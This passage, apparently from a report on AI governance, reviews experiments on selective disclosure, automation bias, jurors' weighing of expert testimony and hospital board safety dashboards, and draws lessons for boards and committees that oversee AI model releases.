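Feedback eventually corrected the error. In the last version in the table, both players learned the true number after every round, along with the guess and their own payoff. Receivers still overestimated by about 0.29 in rounds 16 to 30, and the error almost vanished only in the final 15 rounds. By round 30, the average player had faced about five silences as a receiver and had seen the hidden number each time.

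Other changes had much less effect. Taking turns as the sender hardly improved players' guesses when they got no feedback. When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten for one last guess, receivers were about as far off as before. The researchers also showed players how often everyone in the session had reported and withheld each number. In the first version of the paper, Jin and colleagues wrote that information of this kind improved receivers' inferences, but in the 2018 revision guesses did not change significantly and, if anything, rose. This gives regulators little reason to expect that publishing industry-wide disclosure rates will make readers sceptical.

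Directors and legislators who oversee safety resemble the players who did worst, because they are always receivers and seldom learn what a developer left out. When an incident or a leak does reveal the truth, it may do so years later and about a different model. No version of the game combined fixed roles with feedback, so it is uncertain how quickly people learn if they never play the sender. Film audiences have plenty of practice, but a 2012 study by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, cited by Jin and colleagues, found that studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics before release and that audiences don't fully allow for this.

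More recent experiments make the game more like a real safety report. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, the sender has several attributes to disclose or withhold. Senders who reveal only one expect receivers to become more suspicious about the rest, but receivers do not. A developer that publishes its cybersecurity results and omits its biosecurity results might therefore attract less suspicion than it fears. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin add a public signal that gives partial information about the hidden number, much as a company's reputation does about its next model. When the signal is good, senders disclose less, and receivers make more favorable assumptions about what senders withhold. Receivers can end up knowing less than they would without the signal.

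### Students and safety committees

Most of these experiments used students, and most of the others used adults recruited online. Participants judged products, a fictional school or numbers on a screen in exchange for course credit, a modest payment or, in two of Hernandez's experiments, a bar of chocolate. None had a legal duty to be careful. More importantly, they had nobody to ask about missing information, such as the quality of a bicycle's brakes, whereas a director can ask management about a missing test and refuse to approve a release until the answer arrives. The nearest equivalent was postponing the choice in Hernandez's experiments, which about half of the students with fresh criteria did.

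Other differences make the overseers' task harder. Most people have some idea what a car needs, yet students overlooked most of it when the list was short. Few legislators could name the main hazards of an AI agent unprompted. In the laboratory, senders always had the information and receivers knew they did, but a committee often cannot be sure that the sender has it.

If experts notice more gaps, one knowledgeable committee member could help the others a great deal, as long as that member speaks up about a missing hazard and the others listen. These experiments all recorded individual judgments, so they provide no evidence on how often that would happen.

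## Experiments on deference to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, even though they had the instruments to find it. A committee that sees a row of green marks on a safety dashboard and asks nothing further risks an error of omission.

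### The first experiments

Early research concentrated on pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study of an engine fire in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots shut it down, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

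Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. As Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students performed a simple flight task while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight sessions, 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red, required a response. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid missed six events and gave the wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right.

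| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events overlooked, of the 6 that the aid missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On average, students with the aid followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the study as a warning about the "seductively comforting displays" of modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, because the aid was right 88 times out of 100.

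The benefit depended on how many events the aid missed. The aid raised performance by about 13 percentage points on each event it handled properly and lowered performance by about 38 points on each event it missed. If students had behaved the same way with an aid that missed more events but never gave wrong instructions, it would have done more harm than good once it missed about a quarter of them. A safety dashboard with low coverage could easily miss that large a share.

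Most overseers sit on committees, so it matters whether a second person catches what the first one misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook events that the automation had not flagged (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

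Formal accountability may not help much either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and held some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A director's memory of seeing a test result may be similarly unreliable.

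### Advice from AI and from people

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether people defer more to AI than to one another. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half synthetic. Each face came with a prediction of whether it was real, supposedly from an AI system or from humans, and half the predictions were wrong. Participants agreed with an average of 17.9 of the 40 wrong predictions when they thought an AI system had made them, and 16.7 when they thought humans had. The supposed source made no significant difference to their overall agreement or accuracy.

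Pearson and colleagues found that, among people who received AI guidance, those with more positive views of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. There was no such link with trust in other people among those who received human guidance. This correlation doesn't show that positive views of AI caused the errors.

Teachers were worse at correcting an overly harsh mark when they believed an AI system had given it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the work's five elements were correct, so teachers could work out that it deserved either 8 or 2. When the 5 was too harsh, their own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if they believed a colleague had given it and 1.59 if they believed an AI system had. The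 paper's regression gives a somewhat larger difference of 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference.

Teachers deferred to the harsh AI mark even though they rated the AI less favourably than a human colleague. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people interpret strictness as competence. The teachers least likely to challenge the harsh mark were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. A board therefore can't assume that its most technologically confident member will question an automated assessment.

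Military training may reduce deference, although the best evidence is hard to interpret. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

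The civilians and cadets differed in more than their training. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The civilians also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets, so they had less reason to stick to their own answers. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused it.

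In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, some participants read that the source of the advice had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others read that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after the first description and 4.6% after the second. The description made little difference to civilians, who changed theirs 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the assurance of testing carried no information about whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless regard the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. A reader of safety reports who has learned to value testing may be more easily reassured by an unsupported claim that testing took place.

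### Stating the risk of error

An obvious remedy is to tell people how often a system is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from the colours of cells in tissue samples, and an AI system recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. The system was right on 50 samples and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same mixture of colours.

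In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about accuracy. The three groups' error rates on the ten misleading samples were 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise error than accuracy, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant. Only the students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the task. Earlier studies that Vicente and Matute cite also had mixed results on whether the wording matters. Stating the error rate takes little effort and may help, but changing the wording alone is unlikely to help much.

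The other two experiments replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. In the second, with 198 people recruited online, the warning cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. In the third, with 243 people, the warning made no significant difference while participants were receiving AI advice. They made errors on 32% of the misleading samples with the warning and 35% without it, compared with 4% among people who had no AI advice.

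The warning seemed to help more after the AI was switched off. People who had received advice without a warning still made the AI's mistake on 24% of the relevant samples. Those who had been warned made it on 15%, which was not significantly different from the 6% among people who had never received advice.

Participants' estimates of the AI's reliability suggest why warnings achieve so little. In the first experiment, students who knew nothing about its accuracy put its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still made the most mistakes. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but didn't recognise which samples it got wrong. A safety committee faces the same difficulty with an overall pass rate, because a model that passes 83% of its tests could fail every test of one hazard.

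### The cost of reducing reliance

Another remedy is to delay the advice, so that people think for themselves first. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 80, 77 and 86 participants, who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The advice came from a real AI system that was right 92.5% of the time.

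In the first experiment, participants could ask for the AI's answer or decide without it, and they asked in 27% of cases. Compared with seeing the answer at once, they did slightly worse when the AI was right and somewhat better when it was wrong, though the improvement was not significant on its own. Overall accuracy did not change. In the second experiment, participants always saw the AI's answer but could also ask how similar it had rated the two faces. Those who asked were less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right.

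In the last experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

| Errors per 1,000 decisions | AI answer shown at once | AI answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Participant rejected a correct AI answer | 56 | 40 |
| Participant accepted a wrong AI answer | 21 | 9 |
| Participant and AI made the same mistake, so no AI answer appeared | Not applicable | 19 |
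| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Deciding first made people more resistant to wrong advice, but also to correct advice. When the AI correctly contradicted them, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time. The 19 shared mistakes resemble errors of omission, because nothing on the screen prompted a second look.

A measure that makes people more sceptical of all advice has a serious drawback when most of the advice is right. An AI that is right 92.5% of the time gives about 12 correct answers for every wrong one. If a measure leads people to reject one more correct answer in every hundred, it must also lead them to reject about 12 more wrong answers in every hundred to keep the total number of mistakes the same. The measure may still be worthwhile in AI safety, where approving a dangerous model can be far worse than delaying a safe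 one, but a committee should understand this trade-off before adopting it.

### When people distrust algorithms instead

Many studies find algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice that is better than their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

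People can die when operators follow incorrect automated advice or reject correct advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe how operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system followed its false threat classifications in 2003 and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down in 1988.

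The same people can be prone to both following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates their distrust. The figure counts everyone who kept their first answer after receiving correct advice, and it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with that answer and there was nothing to change. The design would produce about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice among the civilians, and the analysis contains 1,592, so rounds of agreement do not seem to have been excluded.

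People are more likely to over-rely on automated advice when it arrives before they have formed a view, when it is hard to check, and when the system has been consistently accurate. They are more likely to be averse to it after they have seen the system fail or have committed themselves to a different answer. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten samples because an early failure might have put participants off. People can therefore stop checking a reliable system, then lose confidence in it after one conspicuous mistake.

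Researchers disagree about whether over-trust is the main cause of automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They accept that over-trust and limited attention contribute to the bias, but say that professional expertise, knowledge of AI, the effort of checking and the complexity of explanations also matter. They also found that explanations of an AI's output often make it more acceptable to users without improving their decisions. They recommend designs that get users to verify the output themselves.

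The experiments suggest that deference depends on more than trust. Skitka's students relied too much on their aid even though they underestimated it, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. The Greek teachers deferred to an AI they rated below a colleague. Trust does play a part, since participants in all three of Vicente and Matute's experiments who trusted medical AI more also followed more of its wrong advice. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's team thought that beliefs about an aid matter most when contrary evidence is easy to see, and that effort and attention matter more when it is hard to obtain. Such evidence is usually hard for directors to obtain, so making it easier to check would probably help them more than lowering their general trust in the company.

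### From operators to directors

We can infer little about boards from the error rates in these experiments. Skitka's students had to steer while they watched the gauges, and Kahn's participants had a few seconds per aircraft. A director reads one summary a quarter, can take days over it and can ask questions. But operators make dozens of similar decisions and may learn to recognise a system's faults, whereas a director may see only a few releases a year.

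A more basic difference is that the operators had independent evidence. Pearson's participants agreed with about 30 of the 40 correct predictions but only 17 of the 40 wrong ones because they could examine the faces themselves. Someone who saw only the predictions could not have told which were correct. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a mistake counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. By that definition, a director who believes a green mark because the board received nothing else is uninformed rather than biased. Errors of omission are a closer parallel when the directors also have a detailed report or an incident log but don't open it because of the green mark.

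Having people decide before they see the AI's answer is also hard to apply to safety dashboards. Anyone can compare two faces unaided, but a lay director cannot independently estimate whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The results for teachers also apply only partly. The AI label did not make teachers defer more to marks that were too generous, which are the dangerous kind of error on a safety dashboard. But those teachers had a list of right and wrong answers in front of them, which few dashboards provide.

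The finding that knowing in general that a system can fail gives little protection is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in both the flight and the medical tasks, and neither depended on specialist skill. The crew study is also relevant to committees, although it tested pairs of people at a simulator, whereas a board has a chair, an agenda and the power to demand documents. A chair could make one member responsible for reading the detailed results behind each green mark. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, but it would at least prevent every member from assuming that somebody else had looked.

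## Experiments on how jurors weigh expert testimony

Jurors resemble directors more than pilots do, because jurors usually can't check for themselves what they are told. If a fingerprint examiner says that two prints match, the jury has little more than the examiner's word. The American judge Learned Hand described Goldman's problem of how a novice can judge an expert as early as 1901, in a passage that Hans (2025) quotes in *Juries Judging Science*. Most research on how jurors cope with this problem uses mock jurors, who read, hear or watch an invented case and give a verdict.

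### Whether anyone has tested the method

A director who hears that a model is safe could start by asking whether anyone has shown that the evaluator's method works. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), by Jonathan Koehler and colleagues, examined how much jurors care whether a forensic scientist's method has been tested. In the first of two experiments, people recruited online read a 700-word summary of either a sexual assault case with bite mark evidence or an attempted murder case with fingerprint evidence. Each summary included a forensic scientist's testimony and cross-examination. The researchers varied whether anyone had scientifically tested the technique, whether the examiner was highly experienced, and whether the technology was sophisticated.

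Participants considered the evidence stronger when they read that scientists had tested the technique, but this did not change their verdicts. The examiner's experience affected both their view of the evidence and their verdicts, but the sophistication of the technology did not affect either.

The second experiment was more like a trial. Actual jurors, or people eligible to be jurors, watched one of eight videos based on a 7,500-word transcript of the fingerprint case and then deliberated in groups. They again gave more weight to the experienced examiner, but scientific testing no longer made a difference. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* quotes the researchers' suggestion that people think fingerprint analysis is reliable as long as the right person does it. Koehler and colleagues point out that experience and credentials are poor predictors of accuracy.

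They also caution that they changed several things about the examiner at once, including training, past cases and court appearances. A smaller difference between experts may not matter. *You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones and Haga, 2025) compared an evaluator with one year of experience to one with over 15 and found no significant effect on mock jurors. Both evaluators had a doctorate and specialist training, as most people who brief a board on AI safety probably would.

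People can also recognise that evidence is weak and then ignore its weakness when they decide. For *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave 360 people short descriptions of criminal cases in which research on false memories cast doubt on the prosecution. In one case, police had questioned a suspect's 16-year-old son, and the defence cited a study showing that suggestive questions distort memory. The cited studies had either about ten participants or about 1,000.

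Laypeople noticed whether the studies were small or large. In one of the two lay samples, confidence in the research averaged 53 out of 100 for the small studies and 68 for the large ones. But there was no convincing evidence that study size affected how guilty either laypeople or people with doctorates thought the suspect was. This may be partly reasonable, because even an excellent study of suggestive questioning cannot establish whether the questioning distorted this particular boy's memory. A safety committee that agreed a hundred test prompts were too few would have less reason to approve the release as if there had been thousands.

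*The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* reports a similar pattern. Participants rated research-based testimony as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference.

### Borrowed understanding

People can feel that they understand something better because experts understand it. The psychologists Sloman and Rabb named this the community of knowledge effect in 2016. In their experiments, people read about invented discoveries, such as glowing rocks, and felt they understood the phenomenon better when they were told that scientists understood it, although nobody had explained it to them.

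Jones and Haga first replicated the effect with 291 people, using humming stalactites and rocks that melt in water. In their second study, 396 people read about a court hearing in which a forensic evaluator had assessed a defendant's state of mind with "Cognitive Intent Imaging", a method the researchers had made up. The account included one sentence stating whether the evaluator understood the science behind the method.

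| Average rating by participants | Evaluator understood the method | Evaluator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Their own understanding of the method (1 to 5) | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| Their trust in the method (1 to 5) | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| Weight they gave the scientific information (0 to 100) | 40 | 23 |
| Weight they gave the evaluator's testimony (0 to 100) | 47 | 32 |

Most of these differences are not errors, because it is sensible to distrust a method that its own user cannot explain. The exception is the difference in how well participants said they understood the method, since neither group had learned how it worked. Even the higher of those two ratings was close to the bottom of the scale. The study also had no group that was told nothing about the evaluator's understanding, so it is unclear whether the competent evaluator raised the ratings or the baffled one lowered them.

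The effect arose partly because participants felt that the competent evaluator thought more like them. If this carries over to boards, directors who have worked with the same head of safety for years may be especially likely to mistake that person's understanding of a test for their own.

The false sense of understanding seems fairly easy to correct. In Sloman and Rabb's experiments, it went away when people learned that they could not access the scientific information. Jones and Haga compare it to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something until they try to explain it. Before a vote, a chair could ask a lay director to explain in their own words how a test would have revealed the danger. If the director can't, the board at least knows that it is relying on the expert's judgment.

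### Error rates and proficiency scores

Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, tested whether numbers make jurors more careful. They gave 897 people a written account of a shop robbery in which the only evidence linking the defendant to the crime was either a fingerprint comparison or a voice comparison, a newer technique. The expert either declared a match or stated the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio. For some participants, the judge's instructions included an error rate.

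Participants trusted fingerprints much more than voice comparison, and the odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with fingerprint evidence. Telling participants the error rate reduced guilty votes only when the expert had declared a definite fingerprint match. Garrett and colleagues conclude that error rates matter most for methods that people already assume are highly reliable. Participants may have doubted voice comparison enough without an error rate, and those given a likelihood ratio for a fingerprint may already have understood that the evidence was uncertain.

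In a brief to New Jersey's Supreme Court, Quigley-McBride, Kukucka and colleagues (2025) warn that a juror who believes fingerprints are infallible may discount even very explicit statements about the limitations of fingerprint evidence. The error rate in Garrett's experiment lowered guilty votes on average, so the warning probably applies to some jurors rather than most.

An error rate for a whole method does not show how good a particular examiner is. Some crime laboratories measure this with blind proficiency tests, which disguise test samples as ordinary casework. Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, asked 1,398 people, chosen to resemble the US population, to read a trial transcript in which a forensic examiner provided the main evidence. Depending on the version, the examiner reported no errors on blind tests, reported six errors in the past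 year, claimed to be highly proficient without proof, or did not mention proficiency.

The examiner with six errors won fewer convictions and made a worse impression than the one who did not mention proficiency. But the examiner with no errors did no better than the silent one. Jurors seem to have assumed that an examiner who doesn't mention errors makes hardly any.

In a second study, with 1,420 people, a defence lawyer cross-examined some of the examiners. Cross-examination significantly reduced guilty votes and ratings for the examiner with six errors, while the examiner with none withstood it better. According to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, jurors in both studies still viewed the error-prone examiner very favourably and convicted most of the time. The score moved their judgments in the right direction, but it is hard to say whether it moved them far enough,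 because that depends on how many tests the examiner took and how hard they were.

Difficulty is a serious problem with real proficiency tests, because a perfect score may just mean that the items were easy. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that the value of a score depends on how the testers designed and scored the test. They discuss a recent test on matching bullets and cartridge cases to guns in which the false-positive rate was nearly 20%.

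A third party could give AI evaluators a similar test by mixing Kaur's positive controls, the models known to be dangerous, with harmless ones and not telling the evaluators which were which. The board would then learn how many dangerous models the evaluators caught and how many harmless ones they flagged. Crozier's results suggest that without these figures, directors will assume the evaluators miss very little.

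### Eight attributes of expert evidence

Martire, Edmond and Navarro (2020) proposed a list for courts that is more detailed than Goldman's signs of a trustworthy expert. They argued that a court needs information on eight attributes before it can rationally decide how much weight to give an expert's opinion. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* (Martire and van Golde, 2026) looked for all eight in the reports and testimony of 11 experts from an Australian murder case that ended in a conviction in 2013.

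The table rewords the attributes for AI safety. Board briefings are private, so the last column is an estimate.

| Attribute | Question about a safety evaluator | Experts in the murder case who addressed it | Does a safety briefing normally reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Can this kind of test support this kind of conclusion? | 9 of 11 | Seldom |
| Field | Does the evaluator have training or experience in testing AI? | 10 | Yes |
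| Specialty | Has the evaluator worked on this particular hazard? | 10 | Often |
| Ability | How accurately does the evaluator detect dangerous models? | 3 | Rarely |
| Opinion | Is the conclusion clear, with the necessary qualifications? | 11 | Yes, but often without the qualifications |
| Support | What evidence does the conclusion rest on? | 11 | In summary |
| Consistency | Do other qualified evaluators agree? | 1 | Rarely |
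| Trustworthiness | Is the evaluator honest, careful and objective? | 9 | Partly, through statements of independence |

The court heard a lot about who the experts were and what they had concluded, but little about how often they were right or whether their peers agreed. The information experts did give was often superficial. Nine gave some information on foundation, but most of them only defined or described the science, and only one addressed the validity of the methods. Most of the evidence of trustworthiness came from experts stating that they had followed a code of conduct.

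Ten of the 11 experts left out at least one attribute, yet nine of those ten would have met conventional reporting standards. A safety report could likewise include methods, results and biographies and still leave a director unable to judge it. This was one old case, and Martire and van Golde do not suggest that the experts' opinions were wrong. The list is useful to a board mainly because its members need no technical training to notice that a briefing contains nothing about ability or consistency.

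### Cross-examination and opposing experts

In the murder case, some of the information about the bloodstain analyst's ability came from cross-examination. The analyst classified stains live on the witness stand and then conceded that some of the earlier classifications in the case had been wrong. A written report would not have included that admission, because the analyst did not know of the mistakes when writing it.

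Without such help, mock jurors miss many flaws in research. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 people eligible for jury service read about an expert's study that was either sound or had one of three defects. They rated the study lower than the sound version when it lacked a control group, but not when it had a confound (a second factor that could explain the result) or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced it.

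In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews attempts to help jurors evaluate scientific evidence. A scientifically informed cross-examination helped them recognise that a study lacked a control group, but not that a study measured the wrong thing or that a psychological test gave unreliable results. An AI evaluation is especially likely to measure the wrong thing, for example by testing whether a model can answer questions about viruses when the danger is that it will guide someone through laboratory work.

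The content of lawyers' questions also matters. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had 32 six-person student juries hear a claim that industrial chemicals had given a worker cancer. One side's expert presented a sound study of rats, and the other side's presented a poor one with no control group. Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the poor study.

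| Average credibility rating (1 to 6) | Expert with the sound study | Expert with the poor study |
|---|---|---|
| Heard about the flaws, before deliberating | 4.52 | 4.45 |
| Heard about the flaws, after deliberating | 5.07 | 3.52 |
| Heard only about credentials and fees, before deliberating | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| Heard only about credentials and fees, after deliberating | 4.76 | 4.36 |

Jurors who had heard about the flaws clearly distinguished the two experts only after discussing the case. The effect on verdicts is less certain. Salerno and colleagues conclude that deliberation made jurors more accurate only if they had heard about the flaws. But average accuracy rose by about 1.2 points on a 22-point scale whether or not jurors had heard about them, and the conclusion depends on a statistical model that also accounts for how much each juror enjoys thinking hard.

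Juries were more likely to agree with jurors who favoured the sound study when those jurors also talked about the experts' credentials and fees. Similarly, a technically trained director who has spotted a flaw may need to give colleagues a simpler reason to listen.

Opposing experts can make jurors more sceptical without helping them tell good evidence from bad. Hans describes an experiment by Levett and Kovera in which an opposing expert made mock jurors doubt the first expert even when the first expert's evidence was good. Kovera reports one exception, in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and explain how it undermined the conclusion.

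In other studies that Hans reviews, a defence expert neutralised fingerprint evidence by testifying either that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about general methods and error rates was less effective, although a witness who described research on the limits of firearms examination did weaken the prosecution's case. These results show that a rebuttal can persuade jurors, but not that jurors can tell whether it is correct. A board that hears from an opposing expert should therefore ask that expert for criticisms of the specific test, and ask the evaluator to answer each one in writing.

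### Courts and boardrooms

Courts restrict which evidence is admitted, allow cross-examination and let the opposing side call its own experts. A board briefing usually has none of these safeguards. Company staff choose the evidence, present it and answer the questions, and nobody in the room is assigned to challenge them.

However, the safeguards are weaker in practice than on paper. American judges are supposed to exclude unreliable science, but when Kovera and a colleague sent judges descriptions of sound and flawed studies, the quality of the research did not affect whether they admitted it. Lawyers did no better, as some 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony whether the study was good or bad. In the Australian murder case, the defence called no experts, and two of the eight who testified faced no cross-examination.

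Even a willing questioner may not know what to ask. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* lists three conditions for effective cross-examination of eyewitnesses. The lawyer must know what makes eyewitness evidence unreliable, the jurors must know enough to see why the answers matter, and the jurors must be able to apply those answers to the case. A lay director who questions a safety evaluator has to both ask the questions, as the lawyer does, and judge the answers, as the jurors do. A board would therefore probably gain more from having an independent specialist prepare the questions than from urging directors to be tougher.

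Unlike many of the mock jurors, directors can ask questions, and evidence from real trials suggests that laypeople do this well. Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may submit questions to witnesses. According to Hans, the jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% concerned credentials or experience, while a third were about causes and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. In video recordings of the deliberations, jurors discussed the substance of the testimony, and those who understood it best helped the rest and tended to have the most influence. These findings make it unlikely that real jurors simply defer to the most distinguished witness, although they could still have been impressed by credentials they saw no need to ask about.

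Criminal courts also resolve lingering doubt in the defendant's favour, because the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. As one would expect under that rule, deliberation in Koehler and colleagues' realistic simulation changed the verdicts of nearly one in five jurors, almost always from guilty to not guilty. At OpenAI, by contrast, a release goes ahead unless the safety committee intervenes, so unresolved doubt favours the release. A board could reverse this by deciding in advance that certain questions, such as how often the evaluators miss a dangerous model, must be answered before it approves anything.

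## How hospital boards read safety dashboards

Hospital boards resemble the overseers of AI developers more closely than jurors do. They are standing committees with authority over an organisation, many of their members are laypeople, and they have received safety dashboards for years. In England, a hospital board has around 11 to 14 members, most of them independent non-executives (Chambers, Smith and colleagues, 2019, *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards*). All members share responsibility for the hospital's performance. After serious failures of care at Stafford hospital, a public inquiry held the board ultimately accountable, although its members had concentrated on financial strategy and knew little about daily life on the wards.

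### What the dashboards contain

*An analysis of the structure and content of dashboards* (Kuznetsova, Frits and colleagues, 2021) compared the safety dashboards of ten Harvard-affiliated American hospitals. The dashboards had 28 metrics on average, with a range of 7 to 84. Nine hospitals used colours to mark good and bad performance, but only seven provided a colour key and only two fully defined their metrics. A layperson who saw a red box marked "falls" might not know whether it counted every fall or only those that caused an injury.

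Hospitals with more metrics per display did not consistently cover more kinds of harm, so a board can't judge coverage by the size of a dashboard. A dashboard with 84 boxes may look exhaustive even when whole categories of harm are missing. However, these dashboards were not specifically for boards, and ten related hospitals may not be typical.

For *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, Brown (2019) read a year of board papers at eight Australian public hospitals, interviewed 39 board members and managers, and watched a quality committee meeting at each hospital. Five of the boards received a summary table of indicators, and all five tables used traffic-light ratings. Only three of the eight main board dashboards gave the number of serious incidents, although six hospitals included it on at least one dashboard for the board or its quality committee.

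At five hospitals, between 45% and 94% of the indicators came from the hospital's service agreement with the state government. One quality director told Brown that these indicators were not necessarily the most important for the hospital. Another hospital's chief executive admitted that management presented what it had always presented and had never discussed what else the board might want. A dashboard built around the December 2026 accord could have the same weakness, because it would track the company's promises to the government and might leave out the hazards that most worry the company's staff.

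Managers also differed widely in how much they passed on. Every hospital in a state received its patient survey results in the same format. Five hospitals gave their board or quality committee the whole report, four of them with a briefing paper that summarised the problems and the response. Two reduced it to one or more figures that the government also used as targets, and one passed on nothing.

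### Red months and green months

One quality manager complained to Brown that ordinary fluctuations set off red flags, making the board think "oh my god we're not doing well in this" when nothing had changed.

Suppose a hospital averages 10 medication errors a month, and its dashboard turns red at more than 12. If the errors happen independently and at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events. About 21% of months will then turn red even if the quality of care doesn't change. The board can expect two or three red months a year, and has only a 6% chance of a year without any. Each time, it may ask for an explanation of what is only random variation.

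A board that looks only at the light's colour could also easily miss a real change. If the average rises by two thirds, from 6 errors a month to 10, about 79% of months will still be green, even though 87% of all months will be above the old average.

A control chart is designed to separate real changes from chance. It plots each month's figure in order, with a line at the past average and a limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away. For a Poisson count, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, so a hospital that averages 10 errors a month has an upper limit of 10 + 3√10, or about 19.5. A point outside the limits suggests that something has changed, as does a long run of points on the same side of the average, commonly eight in a row.

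| Average errors a month | Red months (more than 12 errors) | Months above the control limit | Months above the past average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 6 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 39% |
| Steady at 10 | 21% | 0.3% | 42% |
| Just risen from 6 to 10 | 21% | 14% | 87% |

The traffic light turns red equally often at a hospital that has always averaged 10 errors and at one that has just become much worse. A control chart distinguishes them because it compares each hospital with its own past. After errors rise, a board would wait about seven months on average for the first point above the chart's limit. But about ten of the next twelve points would be above the old average, compared with about five if nothing had changed, and a lay reader could see that on the chart.

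The choice of target also causes problems. The hospitals in Brown's study did not always set targets, and where they did, the reasons were often unclear. Some aimed for zero harm, which is admirable but turns the dashboard red so often that board members can get used to it. One hospital instead reported only preventable falls, since it could never stop every fall. That makes the figure more useful, but somebody has to decide which falls were preventable.

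### Whether control charts improve decisions

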